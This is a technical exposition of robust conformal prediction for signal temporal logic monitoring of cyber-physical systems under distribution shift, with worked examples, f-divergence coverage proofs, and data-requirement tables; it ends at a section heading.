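# Robust conformal prediction for signal temporal logic under distribution shift

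## Temporal logic, conformal prediction and distribution shift

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time, such as that an aircraft must stay above a certain height for the next minute or that a robot arm must put down a box before a deadline. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a sample of past runs to bound the next run, with a limit on how often the bound may be wrong. Engineers use the two together to check cyber-physical systems such as aircraft, cars, drones and robot arms, in which software controls physical parts. Many of these systems now contain neural networks, and mathematical checks of every possible behaviour rarely scale to them, so a bound with a known failure rate is often the best guarantee available.

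The sample runs usually come from a simulator, because real runs are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. A simulator never matches the deployed system exactly, and the difference can make the bound fail. Robust conformal prediction methods keep the bound valid as long as this difference stays within an assumed limit.

### Requirements as formulas

An STL formula applies to a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the system's states at successive time steps. Its smallest parts are predicates, which are inequalities of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a real-valued function of the state. For "height at least 60", h is the height minus 60. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and the timed operator "until". The operators "or", "eventually" and "always" are shorthand. For instance, "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". Every timed operator has an interval [a, b] of time steps, counted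 from the step where the formula applies.

Besides the plain verdict of true or false, a formula has a robustness ρ, a number whose sign matches the verdict and whose size shows by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute both recursively, from the predicates upward. Their rules amount to these:

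| Formula | True at time τ when | Robustness at time τ |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x_τ) ≥ 0 | h(x_τ) |
| not φ | φ is false at τ | −ρ(φ, τ) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at τ | the smaller of ρ(φ, τ) and ρ(ψ, τ) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at τ | the larger of ρ(φ, τ) and ρ(ψ, τ) |
| always[a, b] φ | φ is true at every step from τ+a to τ+b | the minimum of ρ(φ, s) over those steps s |
| eventually[a, b] φ | φ is true at some step from τ+a to τ+b | the maximum of ρ(φ, s) over those steps s |
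| φ until[a, b] ψ | ψ is true at some step s from τ+a to τ+b, and φ at every step between τ and s | the maximum over s of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, s) and the minimum of ρ(φ, r) over steps r between τ and s |

(Papers differ on whether "between" in the last row includes the end points. Nothing below depends on it.)

If an aircraft's heights at steps 0 to 4 are 72, 66, 63, 68 and 75 feet, the formula "always[0, 4] height at least 60" has margins of 12, 6, 3, 8 and 15, and its robustness is the smallest of them, 3. Any disturbance that lowers each height by less than 3 feet leaves the formula true. The formula "eventually[1, 4] height at least 70" has margins of −4, −7, −2 and 5 at steps 1 to 4, and its robustness is the largest of them, 5. It is true only because of the last step. If the interval were [1, 3], the robustness would be −2, because the greatest height in that interval, 68 feet, is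 2 feet too low.

Operators can be nested. For example, "always[0, 2] eventually[0, 2] height at least 65" requires that, starting from each of steps 0, 1 and 2, the aircraft is at 65 feet or above at some point within two steps. The inner formula has robustness 7, 3 and 10 at those steps, so the whole formula has robustness 3, the minimum of the three.

A formula is true if its robustness ρ is positive and false if ρ is negative, but it can be either when ρ is exactly zero, which is why the theorems in this field require ρ > 0. Robustness also inherits the units of its predicates. The robustness of a conjunction is the smaller of its parts' margins, even when one is an angle in radians and the other a distance in metres, so the requirement on the smaller scale tends to determine the value.

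All the methods in this field use only bounded formulas, which have finite intervals and can therefore be evaluated on a finite trajectory. The formula length L is the number of steps after the starting time needed to evaluate the formula. It is zero for a predicate, the larger of the two parts' lengths for a conjunction, and b plus the length of the inner formula for a timed operator whose interval ends at b. The nested formula above has L = 2 + 2 = 4.

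### Bounding the next score

Suppose an engineer has K calibration runs and computes a nonconformity score from each. The score can be any number that grows as things get worse, such as a predictor's error or the negative of the robustness. The engineer wants a number C such that the score of a new run is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability fixed in advance.

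Conformal prediction achieves this aim by assuming only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the K calibration scores and the new score stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The distribution can have any shape, and the predictor can be of any quality. In split conformal prediction, which the STL literature uses throughout, the engineer trains the predictor on one part of the data and computes scores on another. If the predictor were also trained on the calibration runs, its errors on them would look too small compared with its error on a new run.

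C is the pth smallest of the K calibration scores, where p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof, which is a counting argument. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the K+1 ranks among itself and the calibration scores, so it is one of the p smallest with probability p/(K+1), which is at least 1 − δ by the choice of p. It is one of the p smallest exactly when it does not exceed C. Ties can only raise the probability.

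With K = 9 and δ = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. Let the nine sorted scores be −1.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0. Then C = 2.5. A tenth score exceeds 2.5 only if it ranks ninth or tenth among the ten, which happens two times in ten. For δ = 0.1, the rank is 9 and C is the largest score, 4.0. For δ = 0.05, the rank is 10, but there are only nine calibration scores, so by convention C = ∞, which is valid but uninformative. A finite bound requires K ≥ (1−δ)/δ, which is 4 runs for δ = 0.2, 19 for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01.

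When the scores have a continuous distribution, the probability that the bound holds is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K+1), so with a thousand runs this probability is within a tenth of a percentage point of the target, 1 − δ. A bad predictor makes C large but does not invalidate the guarantee.

### What the probability averages over

The 80% in the example is a marginal guarantee, which means it averages over the draw of the nine calibration runs as well as over the new run. An engineer who calibrates once and then uses the same C for a year would rather know how often that particular C will hold, which depends on which nine runs were drawn. If those runs happen to have unusually low nonconformity scores, C will be too small and will hold less than 80% of the time for as long as it is used.

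The coverage of a fixed C (the share of new runs whose score it bounds) varies with the calibration sample. For continuous scores, it exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters K + 1 − ⌊(K+1)δ⌋ and ⌊(K+1)δ⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) traces this to the scores mattering only through their ranks, which means they can be treated as uniform random numbers. For K = 9 and δ = 0.2, the distribution is Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 0.8, but its spread is wide. 44% of calibration samples yield a C that covers fewer than 80% of new runs, and about 20% yield one that covers fewer than 70%. With K = 999 and the same δ, the standard deviation shrinks to 1.3 percentage points.

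A calibration-conditional guarantee states that, with confidence at least 1 − β over the calibration draw, the resulting bound covers a new run with probability at least 1 − δ. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) introduced this two-part definition for split conformal prediction, together with recipes for meeting it. The simplest recipe raises the level of the quantile from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). For δ = 0.2, β = 0.05 and K = 2,000, the level rises only from 80% to 82.7%. For K = 9 it exceeds 100%, so the recipe gives no finite bound. The recipe is somewhat loose, but a tighter one would also fail here, because even the largest of nine scores covers at least 80% of new runs in only 87% of calibration draws, below the required 95%.

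The STL papers mostly state marginal guarantees rather than guarantees conditional on the calibration set. The practical difference is small with a few thousand calibration runs but not with a few dozen.

### Before deployment and during a run

Offline verification checks, before deployment, whether a system will meet its specification over the whole range of conditions it may face. Conformal prediction applies almost directly. If the score of a run is −ρ, the negative of its robustness, and C is computed as above, then a new run has robustness at least −C with probability at least 1 − δ. If C is negative, the system therefore meets the specification with probability at least 1 − δ.

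In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues apply this method to a neural-network controller that balances a pole on a cart. The specification requires that for 228 steps the pole's angle stays within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of the origin. With δ = 0.05 and 100 to 500 calibration runs, C averaged −0.113, so the controller satisfies the specification with a robustness margin of 0.113. Over 500 repetitions, each with fresh calibration and test runs, the bound held in 95% to 95.6% of cases, as the theory predicts. The example also shows the problem with units. The angle margin can never exceed 0.2, and the cart's position can affect the robustness only once the cart is within 0.2 of its limit, so in practice the 0.113 measures the pole's margin.

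A system that passes offline verification at 99.9% can still fail one run in a thousand. Runtime verification therefore checks, during operation, whether the current run will satisfy the formula, given the states x₀, …, x_t observed so far. Its predictive form uses a forecast of the remaining states. The observations can change the answer a great deal. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin et al., 2022) gives the example of a system that stays inside a target region in half of its runs. Offline, the best possible answer is a probability of 0.5. After 100 observed steps, a neural network's forecast separates most of the runs heading into the region from those that will miss it.

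### Runtime methods that assume no shift

Most later robust methods derive from the two algorithms in that paper. Both algorithms first use a trajectory predictor, typically a recurrent neural network, to estimate the H states after the observed ones that are needed to evaluate the formula. Both draw their calibration runs from the same distribution as the run being observed.

The direct method calibrates the error in the predicted robustness of the whole formula. Here x is the actual trajectory, and x̂ consists of the observed states followed by the predicted ones. The score of a calibration run is its predicted minus actual robustness, ρ(x̂) − ρ(x), which is positive when the prediction overestimates the robustness. Conformal prediction uses these scores to compute a bound C such that the robustness of a new run is at least ρ(x̂) − C with probability at least 1 − δ. If ρ(x̂) > C, the monitor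 reports that the run will satisfy the formula.

Lindemann and colleagues work with unconditional probabilities, which average over all the ways a run may have begun. Their theorem therefore guarantees only that the probability of a run both passing the monitor and violating the formula is at most δ. Among the runs that pass, the share of violations can be higher. If δ is 0.05 and only one run in five passes, up to a quarter of the passing runs could violate the formula. Nothing suggests that this happened in their experiments, but the theorem does not support calling a run "95% safe, given what the monitor has observed."

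Their indirect method is a state-level method, which calibrates the errors in the predicted states and carries them through the formula. For each future step τ, the score is the distance between the predicted and actual states, and conformal prediction yields a radius C_τ. The true state should lie in a ball of that radius around the prediction. The algorithm first rewrites the formula without negations, which is always possible. It then evaluates each predicate at the worst point of the ball and combines these worst cases by the usual minimum and maximum rules, and a positive result certifies the run.

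For this to work, all H balls must contain their states at once. The paper splits the failure probability δ equally across the steps, so each ball fails with probability at most δ/H and the probability that any of them fails is at most H × δ/H = δ. This bound is valid but conservative, because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together and the sum counts them separately. Splitting δ also raises the minimum number of runs from about 1/δ to about H/δ.

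An F-16 simulation in the paper shows that the indirect method is more conservative. The formula requires the aircraft to stay above an altitude of 750 for the next 200 steps, with δ = 0.05 and 5,680 calibration runs. The direct method uses the 5,397th smallest score. The indirect method works at a level of 0.05/200 = 0.00025 per step, so it needs at least 3,999 runs to give a finite bound, and at each step it uses the largest of the 5,680 calibration errors. In 100 test runs, every run that either method certified satisfied the formula, and the direct method's lower bound held in 96. The indirect bounds were visibly lower, but they are more informative because an engineer can use them to find which predicate is in danger and at which step.

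The same paper's driving experiments had too little data for the indirect method. They were run in CARLA, a real-time driving simulator, and left 200 runs for calibration. Splitting δ = 0.05 across the time steps then gives a finite bound for at most ten steps ahead. The experiments therefore tested only the direct method, on two lane-keeping controllers and two formulas. One formula limits the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and the other requires a prompt return after a large deviation. The bound held in 95, 95, 98 and 92 of 100 test runs. With 200 calibration and 100 test runs, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the 92 is consistent with the 95% target.

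Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2023), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, predict robustness directly from the current state instead of forecasting future states. They assume that the system is Markovian, meaning that its future depends on the past only through the current state. They simulate many futures from many sampled states, compute the robustness of each future, and train a neural network to map a state to a low and a high quantile of its future robustness. For a failure probability of 0.1, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles.

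The network's quantiles are estimates, so a conformal step corrects them. For a state with estimated quantiles q_lo and q_hi and an actual robustness y, the score is the larger of q_lo − y and y − q_hi, which is positive if y falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. The monitor widens every interval by the appropriate quantile of these scores, or narrows it if that quantile is negative. It then labels a state safe if the interval is wholly above zero, unsafe if it is wholly below, and risky if it straddles zero. The intervals are wide where the future is uncertain and narrow elsewhere, whereas Lindemann and colleagues' direct method subtracts the same C in every state.

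Cairoli and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated models of anaesthesia delivery, a heated tank, heating in a multi-room building and a gene regulatory network, with a target coverage of 90%. For the heated tank, the intervals covered 90.5% of the simulated robustness values and were 9% wider than the range that contains 90% of them. The monitor did worse on anaesthesia delivery, where coverage was 88% for the formula that requires drug concentrations to stay in a safe range. The intervals for that formula were 2.7 times as wide as the range that contains 90% of the simulated robustness values, and the monitor labelled 2.5% of the states "safe" when they were not. A prediction takes microseconds at runtime, but each new formula needs its own simulations and training beforehand, unless it is a Boolean combination of formulas that already have a monitor. A trajectory predictor works for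 any formula over the same states.

These authors also solve a weaker problem than the one they pose. They ask for an interval that holds with the stated probability from every given state, but conformalized quantile regression, the technique they apply, guarantees coverage only on average over states. Lindemann and colleagues point out in their survey that the stronger property is unattainable in general without further assumptions. Better quantile estimates can only approach it.

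### When deployment differs from calibration

Every guarantee so far assumes exchangeability, which fails when the new run comes from a different distribution than the calibration data. The sample trajectories come from the calibration distribution D0, usually a simulator's, while the deployment distribution D governs the system in use. Distribution shift means that D and D0 differ. For example, D0 may be a high-fidelity simulation of a robot and D the robot in a laboratory, or D0 may describe a drone swarm in normal flight and D the same swarm with one drone that ignores the common plan. Changes in weather and traffic can also cause a shift for a car. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, state that the guarantees of both earlier monitors no longer hold in such cases.

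To say anything about a limited shift one needs a measure of its size. Most of this literature uses an f-divergence. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For distributions on a finite set of outcomes, where outcome i has probability d_i under D and d0_i under D0, the divergence is

D_f(D, D0) = Σ d0_i · f(d_i / d0_i).

For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum and a ratio of densities replaces d_i / d0_i. If the distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Two choices of f give the best-known members of the family:

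- Total variation, from f(z) = ½|z − 1|: TV(D, D0) = ½ Σ |d_i − d0_i|. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D0 assign to any single event.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, from f(z) = z ln z: KL(D, D0) = Σ d_i ln(d_i / d0_i). It has no upper limit, and exchanging D and D0 changes its value.

The general definition applies only when D gives no probability to outcomes that are impossible under D0. If the deployed system can fail in a way the simulator never produces, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, no matter how rare the failure is. Total variation, computed by its own formula, adds only the probability of that failure.

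The following example shows how a shift affects coverage. In this example, the direct method's score, which is predicted minus actual robustness, takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the score's distribution in calibration and in two possible deployments.

| | Calibration | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Score 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
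| Score 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Score 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a score of at most 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Total variation from calibration | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from calibration | 0 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

With δ = 0.2 and K = 999, conformal prediction picks the 800th smallest calibration score. About 500 of the scores are 0 and about 350 are 1, so C is almost always 1. The score is at most 1 in 85% of runs in calibration conditions, which is above the target of 80%, but in only 70% of runs in deployment A. Suppose the predicted robustness is 1.5 in every run. The monitor then computes a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and passes every run. At most 20% of the runs should violate the formula, but 30% do, namely all those with a score of 2 or 3. More calibration data would not help, because the estimate of the calibration distribution is already accurate,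 but the distribution in deployment A is different.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in a less artificial setting. They took one recorded F-16 flight and added random noise to the height at each step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. The formula was "always height at least 60" over 105 steps, and the calibration size was 2,000. The uncorrected direct method missed its 80% coverage target under this rather mild change.

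Deployment B is at the same total variation distance as A, but its coverage stays at 85% because the shift moves probability from the value 0 to the value 1, and both are within the bound. The size of a shift limits how much coverage can drop but does not determine the actual drop. Deployment A is the worst case for its distance because all the probability that moves crosses the bound, so coverage drops by the full 0.15.

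The table shows score-level shift, the distance between two distributions of scores. Trajectory-level shift is the distance between the distributions of the whole trajectories from which the scores come. For either kind, the robust methods assume an upper limit on the distance, called the shift budget ε, and take a higher quantile of the same calibration scores, high enough for every deployment distribution within the budget. They have to allow for A even when the truth is B. The resulting slack is usually called conservatism. The bound is valid but looser than necessary, so coverage is above target or the lower bound on robustness is needlessly low.

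## Proof of coverage when the shift is bounded by an f-divergence

How far a robust method must raise the quantile of the calibration scores depends only on f, the shift budget ε and the failure probability δ, not on the shape of the score distribution. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues proved this for a large class of f-divergences in *Robust Validation* (2020). Their paper is about classifiers and regression models and does not mention temporal logic, but the STL papers apply its theorem unchanged to scores computed from trajectories. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies it to safe planning.

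### From trajectories to scores

The budget usually limits the f-divergence between distributions of trajectories, while conformal prediction works with scores computed from those trajectories. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to draws from two distributions never increases their f-divergence, so the budget also bounds the divergence between the score distributions.

For a finite set of outcomes, the proof needs only the convexity of f. Suppose the function gives the same value to every outcome in a group G, and let d_G and d0_G be the group's total probabilities under D and D0. If each outcome i in the group has weight d0_i / d0_G, the weighted average of the ratios d_i / d0_i is d_G / d0_G. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality), so

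d0_G · f(d_G / d0_G) ≤ Σ d0_i · f(d_i / d0_i), with the sum over the outcomes i in G.

Summing these inequalities over all groups gives the divergence between the two score distributions on the left and the original divergence on the right. For continuous distributions, the same argument uses the average density ratio over all trajectories that share a score.

Deployments A and B from the earlier example illustrate the inequality. If we merge the four scores into two groups, "at most 1" and "above 1", the groups have probabilities 0.85 and 0.15 in calibration and 0.70 and 0.30 in deployment A. The total variation is still 0.15, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence falls from 0.083 to 0.072, because merging discards the information that the first group's entire loss came from score 0. For deployment B both divergences fall to zero, since B moves probability only within the first group.

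The inequality requires a measurable function, meaning one regular enough for its values to have a probability distribution. Zhao and colleagues (2025) confirm that STL robustness is measurable. For a bounded formula, it combines finitely many predicate values by minimum and maximum, which preserve measurability. A divergence budget for trajectories therefore also holds for the direct method's score.

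The converse is false, and the shift in the trajectories can be much larger than the shift in the scores. In the F-16 example with random noise on the height, the noise is independent at each of 106 steps. Raising its standard deviation from 3 to 3.5 feet gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.026 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per step. Divergences of independent steps add up, so the distributions of whole trajectories are 2.8 nats apart, and their total variation distance is about 0.74. These figures are calculated from the noise model, not taken from the paper. For the scores, Zhao and colleagues used a total variation bound of 0.142. With δ = 0.2, the resulting coverage bound is usable at 0.142 but not at 0.74, so it is better to bound the shift in the scores directly when possible.

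### Worst-case coverage of a fixed threshold

Fix a threshold C and let β be the probability that a score from the calibration distribution is at most C. (β had a different meaning in the earlier discussion of calibration-conditional guarantees.) Let g(β) be the lowest coverage that C can have in any deployment within the budget.

To find g(β), merge all scores up to C into one outcome and all higher scores into another. The first outcome has probability β in calibration and some probability z in deployment, where z is the coverage. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between these two-outcome distributions is also at most ε:

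β · f(z/β) + (1−β) · f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ε.

Coverage is therefore at least the smallest z between 0 and 1 that satisfies this inequality. Some deployment distribution within the budget has exactly this coverage. It is obtained by multiplying the calibration probability of every score up to C by z/β and that of every higher score by (1−z)/(1−β). The ratio of deployment to calibration probability is then constant within each group, so merging the scores in each group does not reduce the divergence, and the full divergence equals the left side of the inequality. Therefore g(β) is this smallest z, and no sharper bound is possible without further information about the shift.

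The same reweighting works on trajectories if we weight each trajectory by the factor for its score. Knowing that the divergence budget holds for whole trajectories, rather than only for their scores, therefore does not allow a lower threshold.

For total variation, each of the two terms equals ½|z − β|, so the condition is |z − β| ≤ ε and

g(β) = max(0, β − ε).

With β = 0.85 and ε = 0.15, this gives 0.70, which is the coverage in deployment A.

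The chi-squared divergence, from f(z) = ½(z−1)², also has a closed form. The two terms add up to (z−β)²/(2β(1−β)), so g(β) = β − √(2εβ(1−β)), or zero if that is negative. (Cauchois and colleagues print this formula next to f(t) = (t−1)², which would give it without the factor 2. The formula is correct for the version with ½, which they use elsewhere in the paper.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no closed form, but the left side of the inequality is convex in z, so bisection finds the solution quickly.

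For every f, g increases with β and decreases with ε. g is also convex in β, because the left side of the inequality is jointly convex in β and z. The finite-sample proof depends on this convexity.

### The raised quantile level

To keep coverage at 1 − δ, the engineer needs the value of β at which g(β) reaches 1 − δ. Cauchois and colleagues define the inverse g⁻¹(τ) as the largest β with g(β) ≤ τ. It is the largest β between τ and 1 for which

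β · f(τ/β) + (1−β) · f((1−τ)/(1−β)) ≤ ε,

and repeated halving finds it too. If the engineer knew the calibration distribution exactly, the robust bound would be its quantile at level g⁻¹(1−δ).

With only K calibration scores, the robust bound C̃ is the pth smallest of them, where

p = ⌈(K+1) · g⁻¹(1−δ)⌉,

and C̃ = ∞ if p exceeds K. For ε = 0, g⁻¹(1−δ) is 1 − δ and the formula gives the ordinary conformal rank.

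The proof first holds the calibration runs fixed, which makes C̃ a fixed number. Let F₀(C̃) be the probability that a score from the calibration distribution is at most C̃. The new run is independent of the calibration runs, so in deployment C̃ has coverage of at least g(F₀(C̃)). Next, the proof averages over the calibration runs. F₀(C̃) varies from sample to sample, but the counting argument for ordinary conformal prediction shows that its average is at least p/(K+1). Since g is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of g(F₀(C̃)) is at least g of the average. With R for the new score, this gives

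Prob(R ≤ C̃) ≥ g(p/(K+1)) ≥ g(g⁻¹(1−δ)) = 1 − δ.

If g were concave, Jensen's inequality would be reversed, and random variation in the calibration sample could push the average coverage below the target.

The formula in the papers looks more complicated than this rank. Cauchois and colleagues first take the uncorrected g⁻¹(1−δ) quantile of the K scores and show that coverage falls short of 1 − δ by at most c/(K+1), where c is g⁻¹(1−δ) times the slope of g at that point. With δ = 0.2 and 2,000 runs, a total variation budget of 0.142 gives a c of 0.94, so the shortfall is negligible. For a Kullback–Leibler budget of 1 nat, c is about 59, and the shortfall could reach 2.9 percentage points.

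Replacing δ with the slightly smaller value 1 − g((1+1/K) · g⁻¹(1−δ)) removes the shortfall. Applying g⁻¹ to one minus this value cancels the g and leaves the level (1+1/K) · g⁻¹(1−δ). The quantile of the K scores at that level is the score with rank p. The STL papers state the theorem in the longer form, without this cancellation.

### The total variation case

The theorem of Cauchois and colleagues assumes that f(z)/z grows without limit as z grows. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences meet this condition, but total variation does not, because ½|z − 1|/z stays below ½ for large z. Zhao and colleagues (2023) nevertheless cite the theorem for f-divergences in general and use it with total variation. Their result is correct but needs a separate proof.

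That proof is short. Total variation limits how much the probability of any event can differ. For a fixed C̃, "the score is at most C̃" is an event, so its probability in deployment is at least F₀(C̃) − ε. The average over calibration samples is then at least p/(K+1) − ε. This is at least 1 − δ if C̃ is the score with rank

p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses the equivalent level (1+1/K)(1−δ+ε) to compute sets that contain a deployed system's states with a chosen probability.

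Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use an equivalent definition of total variation that makes the result intuitive. A simulated run and a deployed run are drawn together, each from its own distribution, and paired so that they are identical as often as possible. The total variation is the probability that they differ. The bound can fail in deployment only if the simulated run's score exceeds C̃, which has probability at most δ − ε, or if the two runs differ, which has probability at most ε. The probability of failure is therefore at most δ.

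In the F-16 example, δ = 0.2, ε = 0.142 and K = 2,000. The rank is ⌈2,001 × 0.8⌉ = 1,601 without a shift and ⌈2,001 × 0.942⌉ = 1,885 with the budget ε, so the bound on the score moves from the 400th largest calibration score to the 116th largest. How much this lowers the bound on robustness depends on the gaps between scores in the upper tail.

This guarantee is again marginal. Across calibration samples of 2,000 scores, F₀(C̃) has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the worst-case coverage is slightly below 80% in about half of the samples. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains a calibration-conditional version. With confidence 1 − γ over the calibration sample, an ordinary threshold with target 1 − δ has coverage of at least 1 − δ − ε − √(ln(2/γ)/(2K)). The shift therefore lowers the bound by ε here too, and for K = 2,000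 and 95% confidence the last term lowers it by another 3.0 points. This term is loose, because by the exact Beta distribution of F₀(C̃), using the score with rank 1,902 instead of 1,885 is enough for 95% confidence in the F-16 example.

### How much data and how much shift

The robust bound is finite only if its rank does not exceed K. Writing b for g⁻¹(1−δ), the condition (K+1)b ≤ K rearranges to

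K ≥ b/(1−b).

For total variation this becomes K ≥ (1−δ+ε)/(δ−ε). The following values for δ = 0.2 come from the formulas and not from a paper.

| Total variation budget ε | Level 1 − δ + ε | Rank for K = 2,000 | Minimum K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1,601 | 4 |
| 0.142 | 0.942 | 1,885 | 17 |
| 0.19 | 0.99 | 1,981 | 99 |
| 0.199 | 0.999 | 1,999 | 999 |
| 0.2 or more | 1 | none | no K is enough |

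At the minimum K, the bound is the largest calibration score. The amount of data required is modest for most values of ε and becomes very large only as ε approaches δ.

When the total variation budget ε is at least the failure probability δ, no amount of calibration data gives a finite bound. A better proof would not help, because a deployment distribution within the budget can move probability ε from ordinary scores to scores above any threshold. The limit is stricter for smaller δ. A 99% guarantee requires a total variation below 0.01, so the probability of any event must differ by less than one percentage point between the simulator and the real system.

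The limit applies every time the theorem is used. Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out that the older state-level method, which allows each of the H future steps a failure probability of δ/H, would require ε < δ/H. In the F-16 example, H is 5, so the limit would be 0.04, far below the budget of 0.142. Their newer state-level method avoids splitting δ.

### Total variation or Kullback–Leibler

A Kullback–Leibler budget has no such cut-off. Coverage falls below 1 − δ only if the shift raises the probability of scores above the threshold from 1 − β to more than δ. As the threshold rises and 1 − β shrinks, the divergence this requires grows without limit, roughly like δ ln(1/(1−β)). For any finite budget, some threshold is therefore high enough to keep coverage at or above 1 − δ.

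Finding that threshold may take a great many runs. When β is close to 1, the minimum K is approximately exp((ε + h)/δ), where h = −δ ln δ − (1−δ) ln(1−δ). For δ = 0.2, h is 0.50, and each increase of 0.2 nats in ε multiplies the minimum K by about 2.7.

One can also convert the KL budget to a total variation budget using Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2), and then apply the rank formula for total variation. The next table compares the two approaches for δ = 0.2. Its values also come from the formulas, not from a paper.

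| Kullback–Leibler budget (nats) | Level used directly | Minimum K | Total variation by Pinsker | Level after conversion | Minimum K after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.905 | 10 | 0.158 | 0.958 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.935 | 15 | 0.224 | none | no K is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 144 | 0.500 | none | no K is enough |
| 1 | 0.9994 | 1,807 | 0.707 | none | no K is enough |

At 0.1 nats, direct use puts the bound at the 1,871st smallest of 2,000 scores, while conversion gives no finite bound. At 1 nat, direct use needs about 1,800 trajectories to give a finite bound. At 2.8 nats, the trajectory-level shift in the F-16 example, it would need about 15 million.

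Conversion gives such a loose bound because Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every event, including those with probability near one half. For a small change in an event's probability from β to z, the divergence is about (z−β)²/(2β(1−β)). The product β(1−β) is 0.25 at β = 0.5, where Pinsker's inequality is almost exact, but only 0.06 at β = 0.935. An event's probability can therefore change much less for the same budget near the edge of the distribution, where conformal thresholds lie, and conversion ignores this difference.

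This is a reason not to convert a Kullback–Leibler budget, but Kullback–Leibler is not the better measure for every shift. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one simulated run in a million but in 2% of deployed runs, and nothing else differs. The total variation is 0.02, which gives a level of 0.82, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.178, which gives a level of 0.961. In deployment A, Kullback–Leibler gives the lower level, with a divergence of 0.083 giving 0.927 and a total variation of 0.15 giving 0.95. Total variation suits rare but drastic changes, while Kullback–Leibler suits moderate changes in the probabilities of outcomes that the simulator produces fairly often.

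An engineer who can justify a budget in both measures can use the lower of the two levels. Choosing the lower level does not reduce the confidence, because both levels depend only on f, ε and δ and are known before any calibration run.

The order of the two distributions also matters. The budget here limits KL(D, D0), where D is the deployment distribution. Limiting KL(D0, D) instead corresponds to f(z) = −ln z. This constraint behaves more like total variation, and no finite bound exists once the budget reaches −ln(1−δ), which is 0.223 nats for δ = 0.2.

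### What the proof assumes

Ordinary conformal prediction requires only that all K + 1 scores be exchangeable. The robust theorem instead assumes that the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution and that the new score is independent of them. A simulator restarted with fresh random inputs for each run meets the first condition. The second fails if engineers adjust the controller after looking at the calibration runs, because the deployment distribution then depends on the calibration sample. The proof step that treats C̃ as a fixed number when the new run arrives is then no longer justified. Engineers can avoid this problem by drawing a new calibration sample after the last change to the system, the predictor or the formula.

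Except for total variation, the proof also needs absolute continuity, the earlier condition that D gives no probability to outcomes impossible under D0. This can fail even when the two systems behave almost identically. If a simulated drone weighs exactly 2 kg and the real one 2.1 kg, the two may have no trajectory in common. The trajectory-level Kullback–Leibler divergence is then infinite and the total variation is 1, so neither is useful. The scores may still overlap, so a budget at score level can remain finite. Other distances measure how far trajectories move instead of comparing their probabilities.

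The theorem takes ε as given. The calibration runs all come from D0, so they contain no information about how far D is from D0. Cauchois and colleagues propose methods, which they call heuristic, for estimating a plausible ε from the variation within the calibration data. Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that ε is often not known exactly in practice.

If the true divergence exceeds the budget, the guarantee weakens gradually. The proof still works with g computed for the true divergence and the rank unchanged. For total variation, each percentage point by which the true distance exceeds the budget lowers the guaranteed coverage by one point. With δ = 0.2, a budget of 0.142 and a true distance of 0.2, the guarantee drops from 80% to 74.2%. For a Kullback–Leibler budget of 0.1 nats and a true divergence of 0.2, it drops to about 73%.

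## Proofs that turn a score bound into a bound on the specification

The coverage theorem gives a number C̃ that the score of the next deployed run exceeds with probability at most δ. An engineer needs a lower bound on the run's robustness with respect to the formula. How to derive that bound from C̃ depends on what the score measures. Zhao and colleagues (2023) define three scores for runtime verification and prove a theorem for each.

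All three apply to a partly observed run, where a predictor supplies the H further states needed to evaluate the formula. The engineer trains the predictor on runs outside the calibration sample, so each score depends only on its own trajectory. A bound ε on the distribution shift of the trajectories therefore also bounds the shift of the scores, and the rank formula gives C̃.

### The direct method

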